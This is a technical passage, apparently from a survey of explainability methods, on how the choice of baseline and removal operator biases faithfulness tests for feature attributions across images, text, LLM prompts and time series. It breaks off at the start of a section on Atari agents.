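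But keeping the top features makes the test vulnerable to the codes that Jethani and colleagues found, because a newly trained network can learn to decode them. Adjusting only the last layer limits this because the earlier layers cannot adapt, but those layers then process unfamiliar images, as they do in an ordinary deletion test.

### Interpolation without retraining

Rong and colleagues found that the shape of the removed region strongly affects the results of pixel-replacement tests, and that different tests rank the same attributions differently. Their test, ROAD, fills the removed pixels with the noisy linear imputation described earlier and runs the original classifier on the result. It requires no retraining, and the imputation leaves less information about the mask's shape for a classifier to use.

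The main objection, as with infilling the husky's snow, is that neighbouring pixels can restore what the test was supposed to remove. An attribution that correctly ranks a plain background first then gets a poor deletion score.

Cai and colleagues raise a different concern about any test with its own baseline. Most attributions describe the difference between the input and a particular baseline, so evaluating them with another can introduce bias. A map made with black patches may correctly show what happens when regions turn black and still do badly in a test that fills them by interpolation. Using the same baseline for the attribution and the test has the opposite problem, because an attribution that relies on the classifier's reaction to black will also do well when the test uses black.

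### Combining two removal orders

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, show how easily a ranking can reverse. They compared integrated gradients with two other methods, using two replacements (patches from training images and infilling by a diffusion model) and two removal orders (most important first and least important first). Integrated gradients ranked first in two of the four combinations and last in the other two, and changing only the replacement or only the removal order was enough to move it between first and last.

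Removing the most important regions first is the deletion test, and a low area $A_{\text{most}}$ is good. Removing the least important regions first produces the same images as an insertion test in reverse, provided that both use the same baseline, and a high area $A_{\text{least}}$ is good. Blücher and colleagues propose the difference, which they call the symmetric relevance gain:

$$\text{SRG} = A_{\text{least}} - A_{\text{most}}.$$

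Subtraction helps if the classifier's reaction to the replacement lowers both curves equally. Suppose the areas are 0.6 and 0.3 with a mild baseline, and a harsher one lowers both by 0.2, to 0.4 and 0.1. The SRG is 0.3 with either baseline. But if the harsher baseline lowers the areas to 0.4 and 0.2, because the classifier reacts more strongly to patches on the background, the SRG falls to 0.2. Subtraction therefore doesn't remove an artefact that depends on where the patches are.

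Blücher and colleagues also developed a score for how far masked images fall outside what the model can handle, and found that setups with similar scores ranked attribution methods similarly. They report that the SRG ranked the methods consistently across 40 combinations of replacement, region shape and model.

*Back to the Baseline* could not confirm this. It calculated the SRG for 12 attribution methods with ten baselines on a ResNet-50 and found that the ranking still changed with the baseline, about as much as for deletion and insertion. It suggests that Blücher and colleagues tested too few baselines that remove a lot of information. The two studies also used different attribution methods, so the disagreement does not prove that either result is wrong, but it does mean that a single SRG score cannot replace a comparison of baselines.

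### Filling the gaps with a diffusion model

In *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to keep every test image close to the training data. Their test, FUD, keeps the top-ranked pixels, replaces the rest with noise, and uses a diffusion model to turn the noise into a plausible picture over many steps. After each step, it restores the kept pixels from the original. FUD repeats this while keeping fewer and fewer pixels, and records the classifier's confidence each time. With a better attribution, confidence should stay high with fewer pixels kept.

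A diffusion model might rebuild the object from the kept pixels and so add fresh evidence for its class. To prevent this, FUD adds a push away from that class. If $y$ is the predicted class and $x_t$ is the unfinished picture, the direction of each guided step is

$$\nabla \log p(x_t) - \nabla \log P(y \mid x_t).$$

The first term, from the diffusion model, makes the picture more plausible, and the second, from the classifier under test, makes it look less like the class. FUD leaves out the second term at the start because the classifier's response to a picture that is mostly noise is unreliable.

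Zhu and colleagues tested FUD with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and 11 attribution methods. To measure how strange the test images were, they checked how well a detector could tell them from ordinary photographs. A score of 0.5 means the detector does no better than guessing, and 1 means it separates the two perfectly.

| Test | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion and deletion | 0.90 | 0.88 |
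| ROAD | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| FUD | 0.69 | 0.65 |

FUD came closest to 0.5, but on the ResNet-50 it was only slightly better than ROAD, which needs no generative model. FUD takes about four seconds per image.

The rankings changed considerably. ISA had the highest insertion score of the 11 methods but came tenth under FUD. A version of integrated gradients that uses an adversarial example as its baseline was fifth for insertion and first under FUD. Zhu also led the work on ISA, so FUD was at least not designed to favour his earlier method. But the evidence that FUD's ranking is more accurate is indirect.

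Part of that evidence is that confidence fell more steadily as FUD removed pixels. For integrated gradients on the ResNet-50, steadiness rose from 0.22 to 0.69, on a measure that reaches 1 when confidence never rises. A steadier curve suggests fewer erratic reactions, but it does not show that the pixels were removed in the right order. Zhu and colleagues also see an advantage in FUD's images resembling the originals more closely than those of other tests. But a fill that perfectly rebuilt the missing region would score best on resemblance without removing any information.

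The push away from the class uses the classifier's own gradient, much as an adversarial attack does, so confidence may fall because the push exploits a weakness in the classifier, not because the kept pixels contain too little evidence. Zhu and colleagues give a related reason for testing only the top-ranked pixels: if FUD kept only unimportant ones, the push could amplify adversarial effects and make the results unstable. Their main text appears to start the push after about 5% of the steps, but their appendix limits it to the last 5%. By then, a diffusion model has usually fixed the broad layout, so any snow already generated around a husky might remain.

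A more targeted test infills only the top-ranked region and checks whether the prediction changes. This leaves most of the photograph intact and suits a classifier that relies on the object. It fails when the surroundings reveal what was removed, as in the husky example. Cai and colleagues add that a generative model makes it hard to control exactly what the test changes.

### Swapping in adversarial values

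In *AIM*, Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) avoid both flat patches and infilling. They make an adversarial version of each input by adding small changes that make the classifier fail, then replace the features that an attribution ranks highest or lowest with their values from this version. They chose the size of the changes so that replacing every feature would reduce accuracy to roughly chance.

A comparison of AIM, zero replacement and a version of ROAD that uses interpolation found that the best-scoring attribution method depended on the replacement. The comparison covered nine datasets of images, sounds and electrical recordings of the brain. The winner under AIM differed from the winners under the other two tests in all six types of data and features, while zero replacement and interpolation had the same winner in four. For audio spectrograms, which show the frequencies in a sound over time,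 the methods that won under zero replacement and interpolation were among the worst under AIM.

Hsieh and colleagues give two reasons to trust AIM more. In 30 of 48 combinations of dataset, model and type of feature, it had the highest agreement between the rankings from the two removal orders. They acknowledge that high agreement does not prove a test is unbiased, since interpolation can produce it by leaving useful information in place. Their other reason is a random control. For a random attribution, the two removal orders should give the same average accuracy at every step:

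$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Acc}_{\text{least}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{most}}\big] = 0.$$

AIM was generally closer to zero than the other two tests. But this control cannot detect a biased replacement. Reversing a random ranking gives another random ranking, so the average difference is zero for every replacement. A value far from zero suggests too few random rankings or a programming error.

The linear model shows a bias that this control misses. An adversarial copy lowers the output by moving each feature a small distance $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight. Copying in feature $i$ therefore changes the output by $-\varepsilon|w_i|$, so AIM rewards a ranking by the size of the gradient. For $2x_1 + x_2$ at $(1, 3)$, AIM favours $x_1$, while zero replacement favours $x_2$. In four of the six types of data and features, though not for images, the method that scored best on AIM takes the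 absolute value or the square of a gradient. It is reasonable to test which features the classifier is most sensitive to, as AIM does, but these may not be the features that supplied the evidence.

### Models with a known answer

A more direct test uses a model whose important features are already known. Bhalla and colleagues came close to this with their X-ray classifier, which relied completely on a planted patch. Comparing a saliency map with the position of the patch requires no baseline, although the attribution itself may still use one.

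A model may not learn to use a useful feature planted in its data, or may use other features as well. The linear model trained on Hooker and colleagues' artificial dataset used the other twelve features as well as the four informative ones, so someone who assumed that only the four mattered would have marked a correct attribution as wrong. Checking the model's behaviour, as Bhalla and colleagues did by moving the patch, reduces this risk.

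Setting a small network's weights by hand removes the uncertainty about which inputs it uses. For example, if a network counts red pixels and ignores blue ones, an attribution that gives blue pixels a high score is definitely wrong. However, testing the same network with a blue baseline might reveal no mistake, so the test still needs several baselines.

Testing an attribution method on a hand-built network can show that it fails under simple conditions. Success is weaker evidence that the method works on a trained classifier, because the hand-built network may have none of the odd reactions to grey squares that a trained classifier learns. The correct attributions are harder to know when the test model is more like the deployed one.

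### When two tests ask different questions

Some disagreements would remain even if the replacement itself affected no model's output. Suppose a classifier's output for "dog" is 0.7 if the face or the tail is visible, plus 0.2 if the collar is visible, so the output is 0.9 when all three are visible. One explanation names the face and another names the collar.

| Explanation | Drop when only this part stays (sufficiency) | Drop when this part goes (comprehensiveness) |
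|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.2 | 0 |
| Collar | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness favour different features here, even though both are calculated correctly. Sufficiency favours the face because keeping only the face causes a smaller drop than keeping only the collar. Comprehensiveness favours the collar because removing it causes a larger drop than removing the face, which the tail can stand in for.

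Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, analyse eight such measures by the inputs each compares, the result it counts as favourable, and the way it combines results. In their view, most disagreements between the measures arise because "faithful" does not fully specify what an explanation means. A list of important features could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it. The measures then estimate different quantities, so averaging them would not give a more accurate result.

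The purpose of the explanation can settle some of these choices. Shanklin and colleagues discuss US lenders, who must give a refused applicant the main reasons for the decision. Official guidance gives two example methods, which compare the applicant with the average of all applicants or with the average of those who only just passed. Suppose an applicant scores 40 for savings and 55 for credit history. If the averages for all applicants are 45 and 70, credit history is the larger shortfall. If the averages for those who just passed are 60 and 65, savings is. The guidance permits either comparison, but there is good reason to use the applicants who just passed if the notice is meant to help someone qualify next time.

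Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of baseline is part of the question or part of the measurement, because the answer depends on the setting. For the lender, the two averages correspond to two meaningful questions. For a photograph, hardly anyone wants to know what a classifier would do if a dog's ear turned grey. The grey patch stands in for missing information, so a ranking that holds only for grey patches probably reflects a measurement problem.

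### A test protocol

No single test avoids all of these problems, but a user can design a comparison that reveals them. The steps below are for images, and most also apply to other data.

1. Before running anything, write down the question, the baselines, the removal order and the output to measure. This prevents a later choice of whichever baseline gives the preferred result.
2. Use at least two unlike baselines. One should remove a lot of information even if it looks strange, such as the average colour. The other should look more natural even if it leaves some information behind, such as interpolation with noise. If the attribution itself uses a baseline, include that one too, but do not rely on it alone.
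3. Run the test in both removal orders, and report both curves as well as their difference. The difference alone can hide a severe fall that affects both.
4. Add random attributions as a control, and compare the real attribution's curve with theirs. If covering random regions lowers the output almost as quickly, the test has little power to identify a good map.
5. Measure how off-distribution the images are at every step, for example with the distance $d(x')$ to the nearest training image inside the network. Find the distance that 95% of unaltered test photographs stay below, and report how much of the area comes from images beyond it.

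*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added random removal as a control to a comparison of six attribution methods, to expose the effect of off-distribution images. It points out that removing isolated pixels contributes to the fall in the output. Removing scattered random pixels is therefore an unfair control for a smooth map, because it breaks up the picture much more. A better control is a real saliency map from a different photograph, which has similar shapes in places unrelated to the object.

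If most of the area comes from off-distribution images, the result mainly describes how the classifier handles strange inputs. A low off-distribution score does not rule out artefacts, though, because an adversarial image can look normal and still make the classifier fail.

The invented deletion scores below show what to report when rankings disagree. Lower scores are better, and we assume all the differences are larger than the variation between repeated runs, which is about 0.02.

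| Attribution | Average colour | Interpolation with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Method B | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Method C | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Maps from other photographs | 0.22 | 0.35 |

Here, the gap of 0.01 between method C and the control is the one exception to that assumption. The report can state that A and B beat C with both baselines, that the order of A and B depends on the baseline, and that C beats the control only with interpolation. It should not name a winner by averaging the two columns. The averages are 0.18 for A and 0.17 for B, which would put B first even though A did better with one of the two baselines.

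A report should claim only the comparisons that hold for every baseline chosen in advance, and state the baseline beside every other result. If the purpose clearly favours one baseline, the ranking under that baseline can come first, with the others next to it. Otherwise, the user can test methods A and B on a model with a known answer, or edit the photographs by hand where the two methods' maps differ. If that does not separate them, their order should stay undecided.

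## Removing words, tokens and time steps

Language models accept inputs of different lengths, so a word can be deleted without being replaced. Deletion can still cause the same trouble as grey squares in photographs, because the sentence left behind is often ungrammatical. If it is fluent, it may have a new meaning. Deleting "not" from "The plot is not dull", for example, leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. A sentiment classifier that changes its prediction may be responding to the new meaning, not just to the loss of a word.

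### Five ways to remove a token

Hase and colleagues compared five removal operators for text. Deletion moves every later token forward by one position. Masking keeps the position and fills it with the blank symbol from BERT's pretraining. A language model first turns each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The zero embedding method also keeps the position, but sets all of those numbers to zero.

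The fourth operator works inside the model. In a transformer, each token's representation draws on those of the other tokens in proportion to attention weights. If $a_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and $m_j$ is 0 for a removed token and 1 for the rest, the attention mask replaces it with

$$a'_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}\,m_j}{\sum_k a_{ik}\,m_k}.$$

If three tokens have attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the second changes the other two weights to 0.71 and 0.29. The remaining tokens keep their positions. Jain and colleagues got much the same effect for images by dropping patches from a vision transformer's input.

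The fifth operator, averaging, is a form of conditional replacement. A language model proposes substitutes for the missing token, the classifier runs on the text with each substitute, and the result is the average prediction, weighted by each substitute's probability.

### Which replacement disturbs a classifier least

Hase and colleagues tested the operators on BERT and on RoBERTa, a similar model pretrained differently. They used SNLI and SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and trained each model with ten random seeds. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens. Every operator removes the same share of the text, so a difference in accuracy between operators should reflect how unfamiliar the altered text is to the model.

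The attention mask and the mask token disturbed the models least. The table shows the largest margin by which the better of the two beat the third-best operator.

| Model and dataset | Lead in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 1.61 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 5.48 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 2.42 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 4.72 |

The zero embedding was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token, and averaging was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best operator. Hase and colleagues recommend the attention mask or the mask token for any model that has not had counterfactual training.

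The result for averaging is less secure than the others. The *Supplement to “The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods”* took the majority prediction over ten random masks per text for the other four operators, but used only one mask for averaging because it is so slow. If a classifier with two labels is right on 70% of masked copies and its errors are independent, a majority vote over ten copies is right about 90% of the time. Errors on copies of the same text are not independent, so the real benefit would be smaller, but it could still account for much of the gap between averaging and the other operators.

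Accuracy is also a doubtful measure of how off-distribution an input is when the removal operator generates new text. If 80% of a review is removed, a language model may fill the gaps to produce a fluent review with the opposite verdict. The classifier then gives the wrong label because the evidence has changed, even though the text resembles ordinary reviews.

### The case for averaging over substitutes

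Harbecke and Alt argued for averaging in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2020). They imagine a sentiment classifier that labels every ungrammatical text negative. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece" positive, but deleting almost any word breaks the grammar and changes the label. Deletion therefore makes almost every word in a positive review appear important and every word in a negative review appear unimportant, whatever the words mean.

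Their remedy, OLM, replaces a word with samples from BERT. If $x_{i \to v}$ is the text with $v$ in place of token $i$, and $p(v \mid \text{rest})$ is the probability that BERT gives to $v$, the score is

$$\phi_i = f(x) - \sum_v p(v \mid \text{rest})\, f(x_{i \to v}).$$

One of their examples is the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". BERT proposed 100 substitutes for "forced", including "warm" four times, "cold" three times and "beautiful" twice. The classifier still labelled the review negative with high confidence when the substitute was "cold", but gave that label a probability below 0.001 with "warm" or "beautiful". OLM therefore gave "forced" a high score, while deletion did not. Both scores can be right, because the review is still plainly negative without "forced", but a more positive word in its place would have changed the prediction.

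The correlation between OLM's scores and those from deletion was 0.60 on MNLI, which has the same task as SNLI, 0.52 on SST-2, and only 0.25 on CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. Deletion is especially problematic on CoLA because removing a word can make the sentence ungrammatical, which changes the correct answer. These correlations show that the choice of operator affects the scores, but not which operator is better, and Harbecke and Alt note that there is no general evaluation for deciding this.

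*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) proposed nearly the same average, but measured the change in log odds, as Zintgraf and colleagues did for images. In "It's also, clearly, great fun", replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered the probability of a positive label from 0.979 to 0.890, a fall of about 2.5 in the base-2 log odds, which is a large score for a comma. Input marginalisation avoids most of this fall because BERT assigns most of the probability at that position to a comma or something equally harmless.

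Kim and colleagues found that words human annotators had tagged as neutral had an average score of 0.053 with input marginalisation and 0.175 with the padding token. They also ran a deletion test that replaced the top-ranked words with BERT's substitutes. Lower scores are better on this test, and input marginalisation scored 0.497, the padding token 0.528 and a token for unknown words 0.517. Kim and colleagues left out the mask token because they considered it obviously off-distribution for a classifier trained without it. Hase and colleagues later found the mask token to be one of the two least disruptive choices.

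Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, reproduced the favourable result and then added plain deletion, both as an attribution method and as a test. The SST-2 scores are below, and lower is again better.

| Attribution method | Test that deletes words | Test that inserts BERT's substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Input marginalisation | 0.473 | 0.492 |
| Padding token | 0.437 | 0.497 |
| Unknown-word token | 0.446 | 0.505 |
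| Deletion | 0.424 | 0.507 |

On each test, the attribution method that uses the same replacement as the test ranks first, and the method that does best on the other test ranks last. The order of these two methods also reversed on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human explanations. The advantage that Kim and colleagues reported may therefore come from using the same replacement in both the method and the test.

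Pham and colleagues also used ROAR, which retrains a classifier after removing the top-ranked features. With 10% of the words removed, accuracy fell to 74.6% for the deletion ranking and 76.2% for input marginalisation, so the words that deletion ranked highest were slightly more useful to the classifier. The other differences, with up to 30% of the words removed, were not statistically significant. ROAR has the weaknesses described earlier, but its results did not favour input marginalisation even when BERT's substitutes replaced the removed words.

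Their main objection concerns predictable words. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 when that word is missing. The original prediction therefore makes up almost all of the average, so the classifier's probability cannot change by more than 0.0003, however much the classifier relies on "hot". Such cases are common, since BERT guessed the missing word correctly 49% to 65% of the time on three datasets. Predictability lowers the scores of all kinds of words, so it may also explain some of the low scores that Kim and colleagues found for neutral words.

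Pham and colleagues call this a theoretical flaw. Defenders of conditional replacement would accept the score because "air balloons" already conveys what "hot" would add, as with the snow around the husky.

They also found that deleting a single word lowered accuracy by only 1.1 to 4.9 points on three datasets, which suggests that one missing word rarely confuses BERT. LIME's masks, which remove about half of the words, lowered accuracy by 16.4 to 25.7 points. Filling these gaps with BERT's most probable words improved LIME slightly but consistently under ROAR, but did not bring its attributions closer to human highlights.

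This seems to conflict with the poor result for averaging under heavy removal. However, Pham and colleagues inserted only the most probable word in each gap, and they evaluated the attributions, whereas Hase and colleagues evaluated the classifier's accuracy. An attribution may improve even if accuracy on the filled texts is low, as long as the errors don't depend on which words the mask removed. No experiment here separates these explanations.

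### Nonsensical inputs that keep the prediction

Besides losing accuracy on a shortened text, a classifier can keep its prediction when the remaining words no longer support it. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* using input reduction, which deletes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the others, and repeats for as long as the prediction stays the same.

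One example comes from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. The passage describes how the inventor Tesla used John Jacob Astor IV's money, and the question is "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The method reduced the question to the single word "did". The model still gave the correct answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

SNLI examples and questions about photographs could be reduced in a similar way, often to one or two words. Feng and colleagues gave the reduced texts to crowd workers. The workers' score fell from 80.6 on the full SQuAD questions to 31.7 on the reduced ones, and from 76.1 to 40.6 on the questions about photographs. The workers preferred a reduced text to one with words removed at random only about half the time.

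The models still received the complete passage or photograph, so some of the correct answers may have been good guesses. For example, a passage about how Tesla spent some money contains few likely answers besides the correct one. Guessing can't explain another example, in which the passage named the places where two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised for the Super Bowl, and the question asked about the Broncos. The method deleted "Broncos" first, and the model's confidence hardly changed. Feng and colleagues blame the model, not the attribution, because the low score for "Broncos" correctly shows how little the model used the word.

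The importance scores were also unstable. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one unimportant word was removed. A word's contribution can depend heavily on which other words are present, so it is not necessarily the fixed amount that a reader might infer from a list of important words.

Feng and colleagues explain the high confidence by the way such models learn. Training rewards confident answers on complete texts and never includes examples where the right response is to be unsure. They fine-tuned the models with a second objective, which rewards evenly spread probabilities on the reduced texts:

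$$\max\; \sum_{(x,y)} \log f_y(x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde x} H\big(f(\tilde x)\big).$$

Here $\tilde x$ is a reduced text and $H$ is the entropy, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. The average length of a reduced SQuAD question rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and accuracy on complete questions hardly changed. With counterfactual training, by contrast, the model can still make a confident prediction on a short text that contains real evidence.

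The models in these experiments predate large pretrained transformers, but the mechanism is more general. Any search for the shortest text that keeps the prediction will favour texts on which the model is unjustifiably confident.

### Searching for the best set of words

Reduced texts that raise the model's confidence get excellent sufficiency scores, because a rise in confidence makes the score negative and lower scores are better. If the Tesla question were the model's whole input, "did" would score $0.78 - 0.91 = -0.13$. This matters for the search methods that Hase and colleagues developed, which look directly for the set of words with the best score.

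Their most successful method, parallel local search, starts with ten random sets of words of the permitted size. In each set, it swaps a kept word for a removed one, runs the model, and accepts the swap only if the score improves. The ten searches share a record of the sets already tried, so no set is tested twice. With a budget of 1,000 model runs, each search gets 100.

Hase and colleagues compared it with LIME, integrated gradients, random search and several other searches, all with the same budget. The table shows sufficiency, in percentage points, for BERT after counterfactual training.

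| Dataset | LIME | Random search | Parallel local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 27.08 | 15.38 | 14.16 |
| BoolQ | −1.56 | −2.51 | −3.52 |
| Evidence Inference | −14.92 | −12.69 | −20.33 |
| FEVER | 0.39 | −1.24 | −3.66 |
| MultiRC | −5.90 | −5.97 | −9.77 |

Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search. Its largest lead was 17 points, in comprehensiveness for the standard model on BoolQ. LIME beat it only once, in comprehensiveness on MultiRC after counterfactual training. For 500 very short reviews from SST-2, the researchers could check every possible set. Parallel local search found the best sufficiency score and came within 0.01 points of the best comprehensiveness, while LIME fell about 3 to 4 points short.

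This shows that the search solves its problem well, but not that the selected words explain the prediction. The search has an advantage over LIME because it optimises the same score that is later used to rank it. On Evidence Inference, the selected words raised the model's confidence by about 20 points on average. This may be because irrelevant or conflicting sentences in a long medical article hold confidence down, or because the search found the equivalent of "did". Counterfactual training should make the second explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

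A sceptical user could give the selected words to people who have not read the full text, as Feng and colleagues did. If those people cannot work out the answer from them, the user has good reason to test the words in other texts before relying on them, although the attribution could still be faithful.

### Prompts to large language models

Unlike Steerling-8B, most large language models are never trained on mask tokens. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) nevertheless replaces prompt words with a mask token, describes this as standard practice for text, and claims that it introduces no off-distribution artefacts. The precedent is reasonable for BERT, which was pretrained to predict masked tokens, but it does not show how a model without that pretraining will respond.

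Padding tokens are another common choice. They normally bring short texts up to the length of longer ones in the same batch, and the attention mask usually hides them, so a visible padding token in the middle of a question is also unusual. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which attributes the reasoning of models that take both images and text, replaces question tokens with padding tokens in its deletion and insertion tests. It divides the ranked tokens into at most 20 groups and alters one group at a time, because testing every token separately would be too slow.

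*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) scores a token by how far a small change to its embedding could move the model's prediction. Computing the scores requires no baseline, but testing them does, because the test replaces tokens. With zero embeddings as the replacement, two versions of the method beat established gradient-based methods in 10 of 12 combinations of dataset and model, using models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families. The ranking held on LLaMA and Qwen when padding tokens were used instead. This is reassuring, but both replacements put a meaningless embedding in the token's position, so deletion or an attention mask would have been a more demanding comparison.

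Deleting a token from a prompt shifts the later tokens and may change how the remaining text divides into tokens. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids deletion for these reasons and blocks attention to the token instead. The block has to apply while the model processes the prompt, not only while it writes the answer. Otherwise, later tokens will already carry some of the blocked token's information.

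In the Llama 3.1 experiments described earlier, Sridhar and colleagues measured missingness bias directly by replacing words in exam questions with the string "UNKWORDS". They also tried dropping tokens and masking attention. They note that all of these methods depend on position because a token's representation often does. Across their image, text and table datasets, changing the replacement gave inconsistent results. The exam questions had a fixed set of answers, so the measurement provides little evidence about text that a model writes freely.

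For free text, someone has to decide what counts as the output. A common choice is the probability of the original response. If $p$ is the prompt and $r_1, r_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the response, then

$$\log P(r \mid p) = \sum_t \log P(r_t \mid p, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}).$$

Every token in a response after the first depends partly on the tokens before it, which can hide the effect of removing part of the prompt. Suppose a user asks when a train will arrive if it leaves at 3:40 and takes 50 minutes, and the model responds: "It leaves at 3:40, so it arrives at 4:30." If "3:40" is removed from the prompt, the probability of "3:40" in the response might fall from 0.98 to 0.01. But the probability of "4:30" might stay at 0.95, because the response still contains the departure time. An attribution for the final answer alone would give the departure time in the prompt almost no importance.

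*Tracing the Evidence* keeps the generated tokens fixed because they are the reasoning it aims to explain. This is sensible, but it can create another unfamiliar input. For example, the model would rarely quote a departure time after a prompt that doesn't contain one. Letting the model write a new response avoids this, but then requires a way to tell changes in meaning from changes in wording.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) tries to remove only the information that a token contributes to the probability of the response. By the rules of probability, the response's probability with token $i$ unknown is an average over everything that could stand there:

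$$P(r \mid p_{-i}) = \sum_v P(v \mid p_{-i})\, P(r \mid p_{i \to v}),$$

where $p_{-i}$ is the prompt with that token unknown. This is conditional replacement again, so a token that the rest of the prompt makes certain will score zero. In a long prompt that states the same fact twice, each statement may appear unimportant.

Compute time limits all of these tests. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes that each ablation requires a separate model run, and that these runs must be repeated for every new example. It proposes learning to predict the effects of removal from the model's attention weights. Such a predictor can save time, but it learns from measured effects of removal, so it will reproduce any artefacts they contain.

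The direct evidence on replacements in large language models is therefore limited to a rerun with a second, similar baseline and a measured shift in answers to multiple-choice questions. For an important prompt, it is safer to compare deletion with an attention mask and to swap in a fluent alternative. For example, changing the departure time to 5:10 should change the model's answer to 6:00. This swap tests whether the model uses the time and leaves no gap in the prompt. A later section covers edits to an agent's history, which involve the same choice.

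### Time series

A time series has no symbol for "missing" either, and a model may treat the usual baselines as real readings. In raw data, a heart rate of zero means that the heart has stopped. But many developers rescale their data so that the average becomes zero. If the average heart rate is 80 beats per minute and the standard deviation is 20, a reading of 130 becomes 2.5 and a reading of 80 becomes zero. Replacing the high reading with zero then gives the model a normal heart rate, which is evidence of health.

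Using the patient's own average avoids that, but it can miss values the model relies on. If the heart rate stays at 130 all day, replacing any hour with the average changes nothing, however much the model relies on the high rate. A local average has the same problem with a steady decline, as the CGS-Mask example showed.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, adapted mask optimisation to such data. Their method, Dynamask, gives every variable $i$ at every time $t$ its own mask value. One of its operators fades a reading towards the average of its neighbours in time,

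$$x'_{t,i} = m_{t,i}\,x_{t,i} + (1-m_{t,i})\,\frac{1}{2W+1}\sum_{s=t-W}^{t+W} x_{s,i},$$

and others use a Gaussian blur or an average of past values only. Gradient descent looks for a mask of a chosen size that preserves the model's prediction. The method controls the size in the same way as extremal perturbations do for images. A further penalty on differences between consecutive mask values discourages masks that flicker on and off.

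The width of the averaging window can matter as much as the mask. Suppose a reading repeats the cycle 0, 1, 0, −1. A window of three steps replaces each peak with 1/3 and each trough with −1/3, so the model can still detect the cycle and the readings appear unimportant. A window of five steps replaces each peak with −1/5 and each trough with 1/5, which turns the cycle upside down. A model that uses the timing of the peaks would then receive false information about it instead of losing that information.

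Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, lets a neural network $g$ learn the replacement along with the mask. In the version that preserves the prediction, the altered series is $m \odot x + (1-m) \odot g(x)$ and the objective is

$$\min_{m,\,g}\; \lambda_1\|m\|_1 + \lambda_2\|g(x)\|_1 + \mathcal{L}\big(f(x),\, f(m \odot x + (1-m) \odot g(x))\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two predictions. The second penalty is essential. Without it, $g$ could simply copy the original series, and the best mask would keep nothing.

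The result depends on the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. Suppose a model adds up ten readings, one equal to 4 and the rest equal to 0. Keeping the large reading and replacing the others with 0 preserves the output and incurs a penalty of $\lambda_1$. Removing all ten and letting $g$ supply 0.4 at each step also preserves the output, with a penalty of $4\lambda_2$. If $\lambda_2$ is less than a quarter of $\lambda_1$, the second solution has the lower penalty, and the attribution identifies no reading as important. A larger $\lambda_2$ prevents this but pulls the replacement towards zero, which in rescaled data is the average again. A learned replacement therefore still needs checking. If the model makes the same prediction from $g(x)$ alone, the replacement contains the evidence that the mask should have identified.

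Later methods are explicitly designed to produce altered series that resemble the training data. *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024) contrasts a series with other series to learn replacements that are uninformative but still resemble the data. *TimeX++* (2024) trains a network to produce altered series that keep the original label and stay close to the training distribution. Resembling the data is not enough by itself, because a replaced stretch can look like a normal heart rate and still give the model new evidence that the patient is healthy.

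A user can test for this by replacing the same stretch in several ways, for example with the patient's earlier readings, readings from a patient with a different outcome, and a straight line between its two ends. The straight line avoids sudden jumps, and the borrowed readings keep a natural rhythm. If the prediction changes only when the replacement comes from the patient with a different outcome, the model is probably responding to the new readings. If every replacement changes the prediction by a similar amount, the original stretch is more likely to have mattered.

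## Game-playing agents

An agent that plays a video game affects its own later inputs, unlike a model that reads a patient's heart rate. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to take actions that earn rewards. The situation it responds to is called the state. Researchers often test such agents on old Atari games, where the state is usually the last few screen images, the actions are joystick movements, and the reward is based on the score.

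An attribution for an agent can explain any of several outputs. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The state value $V(s)$ is the expected total reward from $s$ onward, usually with later rewards discounted. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the same total if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows its policy. The advantage of action $a$ is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$.

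### Blurring part of the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small region of the current frame $I_t$ and measure how much the outputs change. If $c$ is the centre of the region and $A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, the altered frame is

$$I'_t = m_c \odot I_t + (1-m_c)\odot A(I_t),$$

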